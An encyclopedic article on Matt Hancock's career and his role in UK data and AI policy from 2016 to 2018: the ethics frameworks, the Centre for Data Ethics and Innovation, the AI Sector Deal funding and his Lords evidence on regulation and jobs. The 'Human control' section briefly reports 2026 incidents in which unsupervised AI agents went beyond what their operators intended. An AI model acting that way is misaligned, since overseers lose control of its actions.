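# Matt Hancock: career and record on technology and AI policy

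## Career from the Bank of England to private business

Matt Hancock, born in Chester in 1978, is a British former Conservative politician. He was MP for West Suffolk from 2010 to 2024 and a minister for almost nine of those years. He was responsible for digital policy from 2016 to 2018, when the government set up its first bodies for AI policy, and was Health Secretary from 2018 to 2021, including the first year and a half of the Covid-19 pandemic. Since leaving Parliament he has worked in private business.

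### Software, the Bank and George Osborne

Hancock's parents had a software business, Border Business Systems. He took A-levels in maths, physics, computing and economics, studied computing at a further education college, and then read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, graduating with a first in 1999. He worked briefly for the family business and for a backbench MP (one who holds no government post). Hancock's home page describes him as someone who "comes from a tech background". That fits his family and schooling, but most of his work before politics was in economics.

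He joined the Bank of England's graduate programme in 2000. Matt Hancock's *Biography*, a longer page on the same website, lists three jobs there: working on the sterling markets desk, serving as private secretary to the executive director for markets, and analysing the housing market as an economist. He took a master's degree in economics at Cambridge while working at the Bank. Christ's College, Cambridge, dates his entry to 2002, which fits this timing.

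In a December 2024 interview with the Institute for Government, published as *Matt Hancock*, Hancock described working as a 22-year-old private secretary in the days around the attacks of 11 September 2001. Banks in London had run short of dollars, and the Bank of England wanted a swap facility with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an agreement to exchange pounds for dollars and reverse the exchange later. Hancock says his boss gave him authority to negotiate up to $35 billion and left for another meeting. He says he secured $25 billion, wrote out the contract and faxed it to New York, and that one bank would have failed if they had not finished by the end of the business day. He was speaking from memory more than twenty years later, so the figures may be inexact.

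In 2005 he went to work for George Osborne, then shadow chancellor, the opposition's chief spokesman on the economy. Andy Coulson, who ran the Conservatives' communications, recalls that in September 2007 Hancock was the adviser who made sure the sums behind new policies added up. On the eve of that year's party conference, Hancock came into Coulson's office and told him there was "a big problem".

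Hancock later became Osborne's chief of staff, a post he held before the 2010 election and the economist Rupert Harrison held after it. Some accounts give Harrison the title from 2006, but his fuller career history lists him as chief economic adviser to David Cameron and Osborne from 2006 to 2010, and as chief of staff from 2010 to 2015, once Osborne was chancellor. Hancock told the Institute for Government that he had held the job "albeit in opposition", and the government's official page, *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, lists him as chief of staff to the shadow chancellor. It is less clear when he took the title. Coulson's recollection weakly suggests some time after September 2007, and according to the Jersey Evening Post, he stood down to run for Parliament in 2010.

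Hancock also writes in his *Biography* that he "designed the Office for Budget Responsibility", the independent body that has produced the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances since 2010. The claim rests on his word. As an economist in Osborne's office, he could plausibly have done much of the drafting, but Harrison was also advising Osborne in those years, and the government's page on Hancock does not credit him with the design. The *Biography* also gets a date wrong, placing the Data Protection Act in 2016, two years before Parliament passed it.

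### West Suffolk and the backbenches

West Suffolk was a safe Conservative seat, so the real contest was for the party's nomination. Hancock won it narrowly in January 2010. The last round of voting gave him 88 votes, against 81 for the solicitor Natalie Elphicke, who was later elected in Dover. At the general election that May he won 50.6% of the vote and a majority of 13,050. His majority grew at each of the next three elections, reaching 23,194 in 2019.

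As a new MP, Hancock joined two select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs that examine a department or subject, question ministers and officials, and publish reports. The government normally replies to these reports but does not have to follow their recommendations. His main committee was the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether government spending gives value for money. He sat on it from June 2010 until late 2012, by which time he was a minister.

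### Junior minister, 2012 to 2015

British ministers have three main ranks. A Secretary of State sits in cabinet and heads a department. A Minister of State runs part of a department under a Secretary of State. A parliamentary under-secretary ranks below a Minister of State and has a narrower brief. Prime ministers also invite some ministers below Secretary of State to attend cabinet without being full members.

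Hancock held all three ranks. The dates below are those in Parliament's official record, UK Parliament's *Matt Hancock*.

| Dates | Brief | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2012 to 7 October 2013 | Skills, in the business and education departments | Parliamentary under-secretary |
| 7 October 2013 to 15 July 2014 | Skills and enterprise, in the same two departments | Minister of State |
| 15 July 2014 to 30 March 2015 | Business and energy, in two departments | Minister of State, attending cabinet |
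| 8 May 2015 to 14 July 2016 | Cabinet Office | Paymaster General, attending cabinet |
| 15 July 2016 to 8 January 2018 | Digital policy, in the culture department | Minister of State |
| 8 January to 9 July 2018 | Digital, culture, media and sport | Secretary of State |
| 9 July 2018 to 26 June 2021 | Health and social care | Secretary of State |

Hancock joined the business department in September 2012 at the lowest ministerial rank and was promoted to Minister of State in October 2013, with the same brief. Published biographies disagree about this first post. Christ's College, Cambridge, for instance, lists him as joining the department in 2013 as a Minister of State.

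Hancock told the Institute for Government that when Cameron appointed him, the prime minister wanted him to "drive apprenticeships", support Michael Gove at education, and keep an eye on Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat who ran the business department in the coalition government. Hancock says he got on well with Cable. He split his week between the two departments and insisted on having a single private office, the small team of civil servants that handles a minister's papers and diary, which moved between the buildings with him. Michael Fallon, an older colleague whom Cameron had told Hancock to learn from, had once held posts in two ministries and found himself writing letters from one to the other.

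In July 2014 Hancock took over Fallon's business and energy posts, and the post of minister for Portsmouth. Liberal Democrats headed both departments, and Hancock says Cameron had him attend cabinet so that a Conservative could speak on business and energy. He got some bad press as energy minister. He announced protection for national parks from fracking, then on national radio could not name a single village that supported fracking. He also drew criticism for chartering a jet back from Aberdeen, where he had signed an agreement with Mexico's president.

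Sam Faroqui's *Who is Matt Hancock, the new man in charge of civil service reform?* (2015), a profile in a magazine for civil servants, judged his performance in these posts "certainly assured". Faroqui reported that some Conservative MPs resented Hancock's closeness to Osborne, and that one joked about it at a party away day.

### The Cabinet Office year

After the 2015 election, Cameron made Hancock Minister for the Cabinet Office and Paymaster General. The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the prime minister and manages the civil service, and Paymaster General is an old title that ministers hold alongside other work. Hancock told the Institute for Government that he was "effectively number two" at the Cabinet Office to Oliver Letwin, a more senior Conservative minister.

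In this post he was in charge of civil service recruitment and reform, efficiency, and the Government Digital Service, the central team that built GOV.UK and pushed departments to put their services online. The Government Digital Service was his first ministerial responsibility for technology, but Faroqui's profile from the time covers only efficiency and civil service reform. Hancock also led a taskforce on youth unemployment, which announced that jobless people aged 18 to 21 would have to do work experience or risk losing benefits. He writes in his *Biography* that he founded the National Cyber Security Centre in this post, another claim sourced to his own page.

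Some of Hancock's working habits date from these years. He learned at Oxford that he was dyslexic, and he reads slowly, so he required a one-page summary on top of every paper, with the deadline, a one-sentence description, comments from advisers and the questions for decision in bold. He also came to reject the common complaint that civil servants block ministers. His rule of thumb was that if he pushed for something three times and nothing happened, there was a real obstacle, often a more senior politician who did not want to say no in person.

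### Cabinet, the leadership bid and resignation

Hancock had campaigned to stay in the European Union, and Cameron resigned after losing the 2016 referendum. The new prime minister, Theresa May, moved Hancock to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS, which added "Digital" to its name in 2017) as Minister of State for digital policy. He worked there on broadband, data protection and the first plans for AI. In January 2018 May promoted him to Secretary of State in the same department. Six months later, Boris Johnson's resignation as foreign secretary set off a reshuffle, and May made Hancock Health Secretary. He recalls her telling him that he was "a digital chap" and that the National Health Service (NHS) needed digitising.

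When May announced her departure in May 2019, Hancock stood to succeed her as party leader. He opposed proroguing (suspending) Parliament to force through Brexit, and called on the other candidates to rule it out. He won 20 votes from Conservative MPs on the first ballot, withdrew the next day and endorsed Johnson, who kept him as health secretary. When Johnson prorogued Parliament later that year, Hancock supported the decision, which the Supreme Court then ruled unlawful.

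Hancock's ministerial career ended over the pandemic rules. On 25 June 2021 *The Sun* published security camera images from 6 May of Hancock embracing Gina Coladangelo, with whom he was having an affair, in his office. He had appointed her as an unpaid adviser and later to a paid seat on the department's board. Government guidance did not allow such contact between people from different households until 17 May. Johnson accepted an apology and called the matter closed, but Hancock resigned the following evening, saying that people who make rules have to keep them.

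### Out of office, 2021 to 2024

In October 2021 Hancock announced that the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa had made him an unpaid special representative for financial innovation and climate change. The UN withdrew the offer four days later.

In November 2022 he joined the reality show *I'm a Celebrity... Get Me Out of Here!* in Australia while the Commons was sitting, and finished third. His party suspended the whip, removing him from the Conservative group in Parliament, and he sat as an independent. According to Newsio, he earned £320,000 from the show, gave £10,000 of it to charity, and earned another £45,000 from *Celebrity SAS*. Former ministers are supposed to consult an advisory committee before taking outside work. Its chair, Lord Pickles, found that Hancock had broken this rule but advised that action against him would be disproportionate.

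Hancock had said that he was going on television partly to publicise his dyslexia campaign, which he pursued both before and after. In 2022 he introduced a bill to require screening of all primary school children. He registered a company called the Centre for Neurodiversity, which The New World's *Matt Hancock's enjoying the good life* describes as his first venture after office, and in 2023 he founded a charity-style body, the Accessible Learning Foundation, to press for early identification in schools, businesses and prisons. Parallel Parliament's *Information between 5th March 2024* (2024) lists him for a motion on neurodivergent conditions and teacher training on 23 April 2024. It was a ten-minute rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new bill, and few such bills become law. Hancock writes that the government adopted universal early identification as policy in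 2023, but he does not say that any of the bills he mentions on the subject became law.

He had announced in December 2022 that he would not stand again. UK Parliament lists him as an independent until 22 May 2024, when he regained the Conservative whip, and then as a Conservative until he left the Commons on 30 May. He keeps the title "Right Honourable" as a member of the Privy Council, which formally advises the monarch. The petition *Strip Matt Hancock of his 'Right Honourable' title following Covid Inquiry verdict* calls for his removal from the council.

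### Business since leaving Parliament

Company filings give firm evidence for only one business, a very small company called Greenhazel Ltd, which Hancock set up in January 2023. BreakingNews.ie's *Matt Hancock Sets Up Tv Company After Reality Show Appearances* reported that he had registered it for television programming and broadcasting. Endole's *Greenhazel Ltd*, a summary of the public register, lists him as sole director. The company filed dormant accounts for its first year, so his television fees do not seem to have passed through it. At the end of January 2025 it had assets of about £19,000, or £89 after subtracting its debts.

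The other reports are harder to confirm. The New World's *Matt Hancock is back* (2026), a mocking diary item, describes him as "running a North Wales-based direct mail company" after he left the Commons, and adds that he has founded a healthcare firm called Havilland. It does not name the direct mail company. Greenhazel's registered office is on an industrial estate in Wrexham, North Wales, so the location fits, but nothing in its filings suggests direct mail.

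The family firm Topwood is probably not the company in question. It stores, scans and shreds documents, and Endole's *Topwood Limited* now shows it under the control of Restore plc, with an address in Essex since July 2025. Companies House's *TOPWOOD LIMITED* gives its address as 36 Abenbury Way, on the same Wrexham estate as Greenhazel, which is at number 37. Hancock's sister was a director, and the health service magazine HSJ reported that he held 20 of its 100 shares in 2021. After Topwood won a place on a list of approved NHS suppliers, the prime minister's adviser on ministerial interests concluded that Hancock, then a minister, should have declared what could look like a conflict. Hancock replied that he had not known of the decision to approve the firm.

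Endole links Hancock to only two other companies, both residents' associations for a property. This does not disprove the direct mail report, since a person can run a firm without being a director, and Endole's list also omits the Centre for Neurodiversity. For now, the report is probably true but rests on one outlet.

The same goes for Havilland, and there is even less detail about what the firm does. Hancock's home page, which dates from around the 2024 election, does not mention it, though he says there that he is particularly interested in AI and health technology. The nearest thing to a description of his current interests is the billing for his September 2026 talk at Nudgestock, a behavioural science festival run by the advertising agency Ogilvy. The talk was billed as a former Health Secretary on trust, power and data, and on why "learning to trust data" will be the basis of how people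 manage their own health.

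## AI bodies and data rules set up from 2016 to 2018

Hancock's first AI-related policy dates from his year at the Cabinet Office. Over the next two years, the government promised an ethics body, commissioned a review of the AI industry, agreed a funding deal with companies and rewrote data protection law. Hancock was a minister throughout, but he usually shared the work with other ministers, and some of it began before he arrived or finished after he left.

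### The Data Science Ethical Framework

On 19 May 2016 Hancock launched the Data Science Ethical Framework, a 17-page guide for civil servants who wanted to use large datasets and machine learning in policy work. According to Policy Lab's *Data Dilemmas* (2016), a civil service blog post, the Government Digital Service had spent 18 months on it with the Office for National Statistics and other public bodies, which puts the start in late 2014, about six months before Hancock joined the department. Officials consulted outside experts, studied how data scientists in government made decisions, and had the polling firm Ipsos MORI run public workshops and a survey.

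Hancock published the framework and made the case for it. In *Data Science Ethical Framework launch*, he said he wanted people in government to feel confident using new techniques, and that "the biggest risk would be to do nothing".

The framework had six principles, which *Data Science ethics* (2015), a post introducing an earlier draft, explains in plain terms:

- Start with a clear user need and public benefit, because these justify how sensitive the data and how intrusive the method can be.
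- Use the least intrusive data and tools that will do the job, for instance by removing identities or working with totals.
- Build robust models, be clear about how confident they are, and look for bias in the data.
- Be alert to public perceptions, meaning what an ordinary person in the street would think of the project.
- Be as open and accountable as possible, with some exceptions for public protection work.
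- Keep data secure.

Each principle came with a checklist. The answers could form the basis of a privacy impact assessment, a written review of a project's privacy risks.

Essex County Council tried the checklist on a prototype for predicting where people were at high risk of domestic abuse. According to GDS's *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017), a prediction might label people who had never experienced abuse, but failing to share data might allow preventable harm. The checklist's question about data quality led the team to combine its dataset with others, since a single source could be skewed, although this account comes from the framework's own publisher.

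Outside experts were much harsher. Raab and Clarke (2016), in *Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework*, called the framework "seriously deficient". Their main complaint was that it never required a team to weigh the case for and against a project and decide whether to go ahead. The process assumed that the benefit would justify the intrusion. They also noticed that the final version of the openness principle added the words "without putting your project at risk". And they argued that the framework confused ethics with public opinion, because finding out what people will accept does not settle what officials ought to do.

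I think the framework's own wording supports most of this. Their claim that the drafting did not seem to result from consultation with the public is weaker, because Ipsos MORI had run such a consultation and it appears in their own reference list.

Hancock published a replacement, the Data Ethics Framework, in June 2018, when he was Secretary of State at DCMS. By then DCMS had taken over data policy from the Government Digital Service. UKAuthority's *Seven principles come with workbook and consultation on how Centre for Data* lists the new principles for officials, which included knowing the relevant law, understanding the limits of their data and working within their skills. Public perception was no longer a separate principle. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, said in Computer Weekly's *DCMS sets out plans for National Data Strategy* that every government data scientist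 should get the new framework on day one.

### The route to an ethics body

The proposal for a national data ethics body predated Hancock's time as digital minister. In February 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a Council of Data Ethics inside the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Conservative manifesto of May 2017 promised a "Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament on data use and "how best to prevent its abuse", according to the text reproduced in medConfidential's *A first look at the Manifestos*.

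The Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities and social sciences, published their own proposal on 29 June 2017. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) summarises their plan for an independent body that would monitor how organisations used data, set standards and suggest solutions where interests clashed. The body would work alongside the Information Commissioner, the regulator that enforces data protection law, and would not replace it.

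Hancock went on BBC radio the same day. Research Professional News reported that he agreed on the need for "strong governance" and backed a body to advise government on data ethics. His party had promised such a body six weeks earlier, so this did not commit him to much. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 10th July 2017* (2017) records Lord Ashton, a junior minister in the same department, telling the Lords that the government had not settled the proposed commission's structure, function or remit.

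In November, the *Autumn Budget 2017* announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that would work with government, regulators and industry. It also set aside more than £75 million for recommendations from a separate review of AI, but gave no figure for the centre. In *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, Davis (2018) reported on a speech by Theresa May in Davos and put the centre's cost at £9 million. The centre's chair later told MPs, in a session published by UK Parliament, that he had £2.5 million for the next 12 months.

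The manifesto's commission was meant to prevent abuse and advise Parliament. The Budget's centre was instead meant to enable "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation", and the Budget did not mention advice to Parliament. The new emphasis matches what Hancock had said in 2016, but it is unclear how much of it was his doing.

In June 2018 Hancock named Roger Taylor, co-founder of the healthcare data company Dr Foster, as the centre's first chair and opened a consultation on how it should work. He moved to the health department a few weeks later. His successor, Jeremy Wright, appointed the eleven board members that November, as Computer Weekly's *Jeremy Wright announces Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board* (2018) reported. They included the fertility scientist Robert Winston and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The centre's first projects, on bias in algorithmic decisions and on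 the use of data to shape what people see online, also began under Wright.

### Why the centre had no powers

Hancock explained the design to the House of Lords committee on AI on 12 December 2017, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. He began with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. He said that when those technologies were new, they offered great medical promise and raised profound ethical questions, and the authority had led the ethical thinking and public advocacy while also handling practical issues. He wanted a similar body for AI that combined technical experts' knowledge of what could be done with ethicists' understanding of what should be done.

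The comparison is limited because the fertility authority issues licences and can revoke them. Hancock acknowledged the difference later in the session, saying the centre's powers would be closer to those of the National Infrastructure Commission, which recommends policies to government and leaves ministers to carry them out.

One reason he gave for this was that the Information Commissioner already handled enforcement. He also argued that a body at arm's length would write better standards for sharing data, because standards written by regulators "become crusty". His third reason was that companies wanted someone else to answer some questions. He gave the example of driverless cars, where programmers have to write down the ethical choices that human drivers make implicitly, and manufacturers can reasonably say that society should decide what those choices are.

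Hancock wanted the organisation thinking about the ethics of AI to be separate from the one promoting AI research. He thought the Alan Turing Institute could not do the ethics work because it took industrial sponsorship and developed AI directly for companies. That is a good argument against the Commons committee's 2016 plan, but a weaker one for the independence of the centre itself, which sat inside a government department that was also responsible for promoting the technology industry. The June 2018 consultation said the government meant to give the centre a statutory basis, but no government did.

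### The Hall-Pesenti review and what it produced

The government announced an independent review of the AI industry in its Digital Strategy of March 2017. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led it and reported on 15 October. The government's press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), groups their 18 recommendations under four headings:

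- **Skills:** a master's programme funded by industry, and conversion courses for people from other fields.
- **Data:** easier and safer access to data, including data from publicly funded research.
- **Research:** making the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI.
- **Uptake:** helping organisations, including public services, to understand how AI could be useful to them.

The ministers quoted in the release are Karen Bradley, then Culture Secretary, and Greg Clark, the Business Secretary. Hancock was Bradley's minister for digital policy, so the subject was part of his brief, but Hall and Pesenti did the analysis and made the recommendations.

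Two bodies followed, the Office for AI and the AI Council. The Office for AI was a joint unit of the digital and business departments. Hancock told the Lords committee that it would consist of civil servants reporting to ministers and would manage AI policy across government, without claiming independence. The AI Council was a panel from industry and research. Hall wrote in *Maintaining UK's lead AI technology* that its purpose was to bring together everyone with a stake in AI and make sure the review's recommendations went ahead. Its first chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX. Wright said the government was still "establishing" the council in November 2018, four months after Hancock had left.

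The review also proposed data trusts, which are agreed legal and practical arrangements for organisations to share data safely. Hancock had told the Lords that the ethics centre should oversee their development, but the Office for AI ran the pilots with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit. Wright's Computer Weekly article, *Putting the UK at the forefront of ethics and innovation in AI*, gave food waste, flood risk and animal poaching as examples of problems the trusts might help with.

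### How much of the billion pounds was new

Hancock and Clark launched the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018. Hancock said in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal* that the deal committed government and industry "to the tune of a billion pounds".

The actual total behind the £1 billion headline figure was £945 million. UKAuthority's *New document highlights £1 billion funding to promote development of artificial intelligence* splits this into £603 million of new contributions from government, industry and academia, and £342 million from existing budgets. Just over £300 million of the new money was public and almost £300 million was private, so new public money made up about a third of the headline figure.

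Even that third may include some money already announced. The Budget had promised its £75 million for the review's recommendations five months earlier, and it is unclear whether the deal's total includes that money.

In October 2020 the science minister, Amanda Solloway, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020) that the government was paying for 1,000 new PhDs over five years at 16 training centres, £50 million of research fellowships, and 2,500 places on conversion courses, with up to 1,000 scholarships. She was describing her own government's programme, and many of the students had yet to start.

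### The Data Protection Act and the constituency app

The Data Protection Act 2018 was the only one of these measures with legal force. Much of its content came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016, before Hancock was digital minister. The Act set the rules that the GDPR left to each country and covered areas outside the GDPR, such as policing and the intelligence services.

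Hancock was digital minister when his department introduced the Data Protection Bill in September 2017. Lord Ashton took it through the Lords. Hancock, by then Secretary of State, opened the main Commons debate in March 2018, and the bill became law on 23 May, two days before the GDPR took effect. In a speech on 24 May (*Matt Hancock speaking at VivaTech in Paris*), he praised the GDPR and predicted that it would set standards around the world.

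The important rules for AI concerned decisions made solely by machine. Under the GDPR, people had a right not to be subject to such a decision if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, the person had given explicit consent, or the law authorised it. For decisions authorised by law, section 14 of the Act required the organisation to tell the person in writing that a machine had made the decision. The person then had a month to ask the organisation to reconsider it or to make a new decision that was not solely automated.

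The rules covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so they did not apply if an official made a genuine decision after reading an algorithm's risk score. Most of the projects the 2016 framework was meant for, including the one in Essex, would probably have fallen outside them.

On 1 February 2018, while the bill was in Parliament, Hancock launched a smartphone app, named after himself, for his constituents in West Suffolk. It worked like a small social network, where he posted updates and videos and users could talk to each other. Privacy campaigners objected to how much personal information its terms let it collect. Some iPhone users also found that they could upload pictures after refusing the app access to their photos. This second complaint was probably less serious than it sounded, since Apple's software lets users share a single picture without giving an app access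 to their whole library. But it was embarrassing for the minister in charge of data protection. The app was still running when Hancock was Health Secretary.

### What happened to them by 2026

None of the three bodies still exists in its original form. In February 2023 the government moved technology policy into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which absorbed or closed them over the following year.

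| Body or measure | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Science Ethical Framework | Replaced in June 2018; successor revised in 2020 and 2025 | In use as the Data and AI Ethics Framework |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | New role in 2021; advisory board closed in 2023; renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 | Original name and board gone |
| Office for AI | Moved to the new department in 2023, then merged into its AI policy directorate | No longer a separate unit |
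| AI Council | Published its AI Roadmap in January 2021 | Closed in 2023 |
| AI Sector Deal | Last updated in May 2019 | Withdrawn |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force |

The 2025 Act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions solely by machine, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and challenge the result, and provide human review on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

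The ethics framework has lasted best. Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced a version that covers AI explicitly and adds principles on privacy, safety, environmental sustainability and effects on society. The team responsible for the framework is in the Government Digital Service, where the first version began.

Published assessments of the bodies are mixed. A Lords follow-up report in December 2020 commended the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" but recommended better coordination, led by a cabinet committee. It also called for faster progress on data trusts and for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to produce national standards for ethical AI. DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) did not commit to the standards, saying ministers were still considering the centre's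 future functions.

The government's own review of the centre came later that year. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2021), ministers said the centre's first two years had shown that "more active support is needed" for responsible innovation. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) accordingly described a centre that would help partners run practical projects, such as new schemes for sharing data. This role was quite different from the one Hancock had described to the Lords, in which the centre was supposed to lead the country's thinking on what AI should be allowed to do.

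## What Hancock has argued about AI

Hancock explained his views on AI most fully on 12 December 2017, when he and Lord Henley, a junior business minister, answered questions from the House of Lords committee on AI. UK Parliament published the transcript. This was the twentieth of the committee's 22 public sessions, and the peers had also received about 225 written submissions, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018). They had already heard most of the objections to government policy, and they put several to Hancock.

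He broadly thought that AI would do a great deal of good, that it was coming whatever ministers did, and that government should encourage it while limiting the harm. He told an AI ethics conference that month that this meant "allowing freedom but ensuring a proper framework is in place", Verdict reported. He also thought that no other country was doing the ethical thinking this required.

Hancock began the session by announcing that the consultancy Oxford Insights had that day ranked the UK first in the world for its readiness to adopt AI. Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, pointed out that one reason for the ranking was the government's success in putting its own services online, which is narrower than readiness across the economy. Lord Hollick, a Labour peer and businessman, cited figures from the telecoms regulator showing that 1.7% of British premises had a full-fibre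 connection, compared with 53% in Japan. Hancock replied that Britain had deliberately brought slower "superfast" broadband to nearly everyone first, and that the market would deliver most of the fibre. He would not give a target for the next five years.

Hancock cited chatbots in local councils and software that spots fraud as examples of government using AI, and expected planning and traffic management to follow. He thought the biggest barrier was culture, because it is easier to keep running a service the same way. He proposed a group of enthusiasts at the centre of government who would work with the officials who knew each policy area. He also wanted buying rules under which government would ask suppliers to solve a problem instead of repeating the last contract.

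### Existing regulators instead of one for AI

Hollick asked whether existing regulators could handle AI, especially explaining its decisions and settling who is liable for them, or whether AI needed its own regulator. Hancock preferred the existing regulators, with updated rules.

His main reason was that AI has uses in every industry. Ridley suggested that AI was more like electricity, which every industry uses, than like fertility treatment, which has its own regulator. Hancock called this distinction "mission-critical" and said every regulator would have to understand how AI was affecting its sector. This was somewhat at odds with his use of the fertility regulator, earlier in the session, as a model for his ethics centre. Many rules predated the technology, and he expected Parliament to review them area by area, as it was already doing for driverless vehicles.

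He also wanted regulators to change their attitude, using the Financial Conduct Authority's regulatory sandbox as a model. The sandbox lets firms try new products under supervision before permanent rules are set. Hancock said a regulator running a sandbox answers a new idea with "Yes, so long as you show me how it's working", rather than the usual "Not unless you can prove that it works". The usual answer can leave a firm stuck, since it cannot get proof without trying the product. The Budget had created a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund to spread the approach, and Hancock thought finance and transport had made a start, with health further behind.

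Hancock argued that the Information Commissioner already regulated the core of AI, because the Commissioner regulates the use of data and "ultimately AI is a big-data technology". This was a reasonable description of the systems people worried about in 2017, such as software that scores loan applicants using their personal records. But data protection law covers information about identifiable people. It is much less applicable to an AI system that writes faulty code or attacks a computer network, where the danger comes from what the system can do.

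Hancock did not answer Hollick's specific points about explanation and liability. Lord Puttnam, a film producer and Labour peer, said the smart regulators Hancock wanted would need excellent lawyers, but the Commissioner's office had a cap on salaries. Hancock called this "a very good point" but did not promise to support Puttnam's amendment to remove the cap.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence mostly agreed with Hancock. *AI in the UK*, its April 2018 report, rejected a general law on AI at that stage and concluded that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with AI. But it also wanted the government's new AI bodies to look for gaps in the existing rules, and regulators to have enough money for the extra work. Rishi Sunak's government adopted much the same approach in a 2023 white paper.

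At the end of 2026 Britain still has no general AI law and no single AI regulator, so this part of Hancock's position has lasted. The main addition is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models but has no powers to regulate. It examines models before anyone has decided what to use them for. Nobody had this job in Hancock's scheme, in which sector regulators examine AI when someone uses it in a bank or a hospital.

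### Human control

Neither the ministers nor the peers raised the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system or that one might cause a catastrophe. The idea was familiar by then, and Stephen Hawking had warned about it on the BBC in 2014. But the AI systems in use in 2017 did narrow tasks, and Hancock's examples that afternoon reflected this.

The government now treats control of AI as a central problem. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had intended (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases. The operators had set a task, usually with some rules, and then left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no supervision.

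On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He said AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

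- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The legislation he promised that day was on cyber security, and he did not announce an AI regulator.

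Hancock would probably have few objections to the international part. In 2017 a peer asked him whether the world needed a joint effort on AI standards and whether Britain could lead it. He said yes to both, and he had attended G7 and G20 discussions on the subject. His case for sandboxes is weaker. Letting a firm go ahead and watching what happens is sensible if the regulator can see the problem and stop the product in time. Hancock took for granted those two conditions, which Burnham's first guardrail tries to secure.

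### Jobs

Hancock's earlier answers on work were cautious. In a written answer from March 2017 (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*), he responded to a question about AI and the workplace by pointing to a Government Office for Science report and the Hall-Pesenti review, which had just begun.

In December he gave the Lords committee a fuller argument. Jobs that machines could do would go, he said, and the question was whether the country was doing enough to create and attract new ones. He said government should help the people whose jobs disappeared as well as the firms causing the disruption. He quoted a slogan he admired, "automate the work and humanise the jobs", and said he believed deeply that some things would always need a human. People had worried about this before. Keynes wrote about technological unemployment, and Harold Wilson talked about the end of employment while in opposition.

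Hancock also said that, while researching the subject, he had found he was descended from Richard Hancock, a Luddite leader from a family of hand-weavers. By his account, Richard led a mob of 1,000 in smashing looms across Nottinghamshire and ended up in Australia. Hancock said he hoped his family was still sensitive to people who lose work to machines, but now recognised that violence was not the answer.

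Lord Giddens, a sociologist and Labour peer, had asked the ministers in advance not to repeat the "homilies" about full employment and new jobs always turning up. When they did, he explained why the past might be a poor guide. Farming once employed 60% of the population and now employs 1%. Manufacturing fell from 40% to 8% or 9%. Each time, people moved into other work, and most ended up in services. If machines now take over a large share of those jobs, there is no obvious fourth sector for people to move to.

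Hancock replied that the question made no difference to policy. He argued that the country needed to develop new jobs and train people for them whether or not this time was different.

This was a decent answer for the short term, since training is useful whether or not new jobs appear. But it does not really address Giddens's objection. Hancock's policy was right only if Giddens was wrong, or at least wrong for a good while, because retraining is most of what people need only if there are new jobs to move into. Otherwise, retrained workers will compete for too few jobs, and government has to think about how people without work will get an income.

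The Lords committee took a middle view in its report. It expected AI to improve some jobs, eliminate many and create others that nobody could yet name, and it called for heavy spending on skills. AI has since developed in the direction Giddens feared. Narayan told Parliament that the best models can increasingly complete long and complex tasks with little human involvement beyond setting them. That weakens the case for Hancock's confidence that certain work will still be done by people, though a machine that can do most of a job's tasks does not always eliminate the job.

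### Selling British AI firms abroad

Puttnam asked whether Hancock was worried that large American companies were buying most of the best British AI start-ups. Puttnam thought Britain was good at research and quick to adopt new products, but bad at building and keeping big businesses, while Germany, Japan, Korea, France and China all had policies for keeping theirs. His example was ARM, the Cambridge company whose chip designs are in most of the world's smartphones, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank had bought in 2016 for £24 billion. He called the sale tragic, and said that defence spending had built ARM and that no American government would let such a company go to China.

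His underlying question was fair, but he got some details wrong. SoftBank is Japanese, not Chinese, and ARM grew out of Acorn, which made home computers for schools and the BBC.

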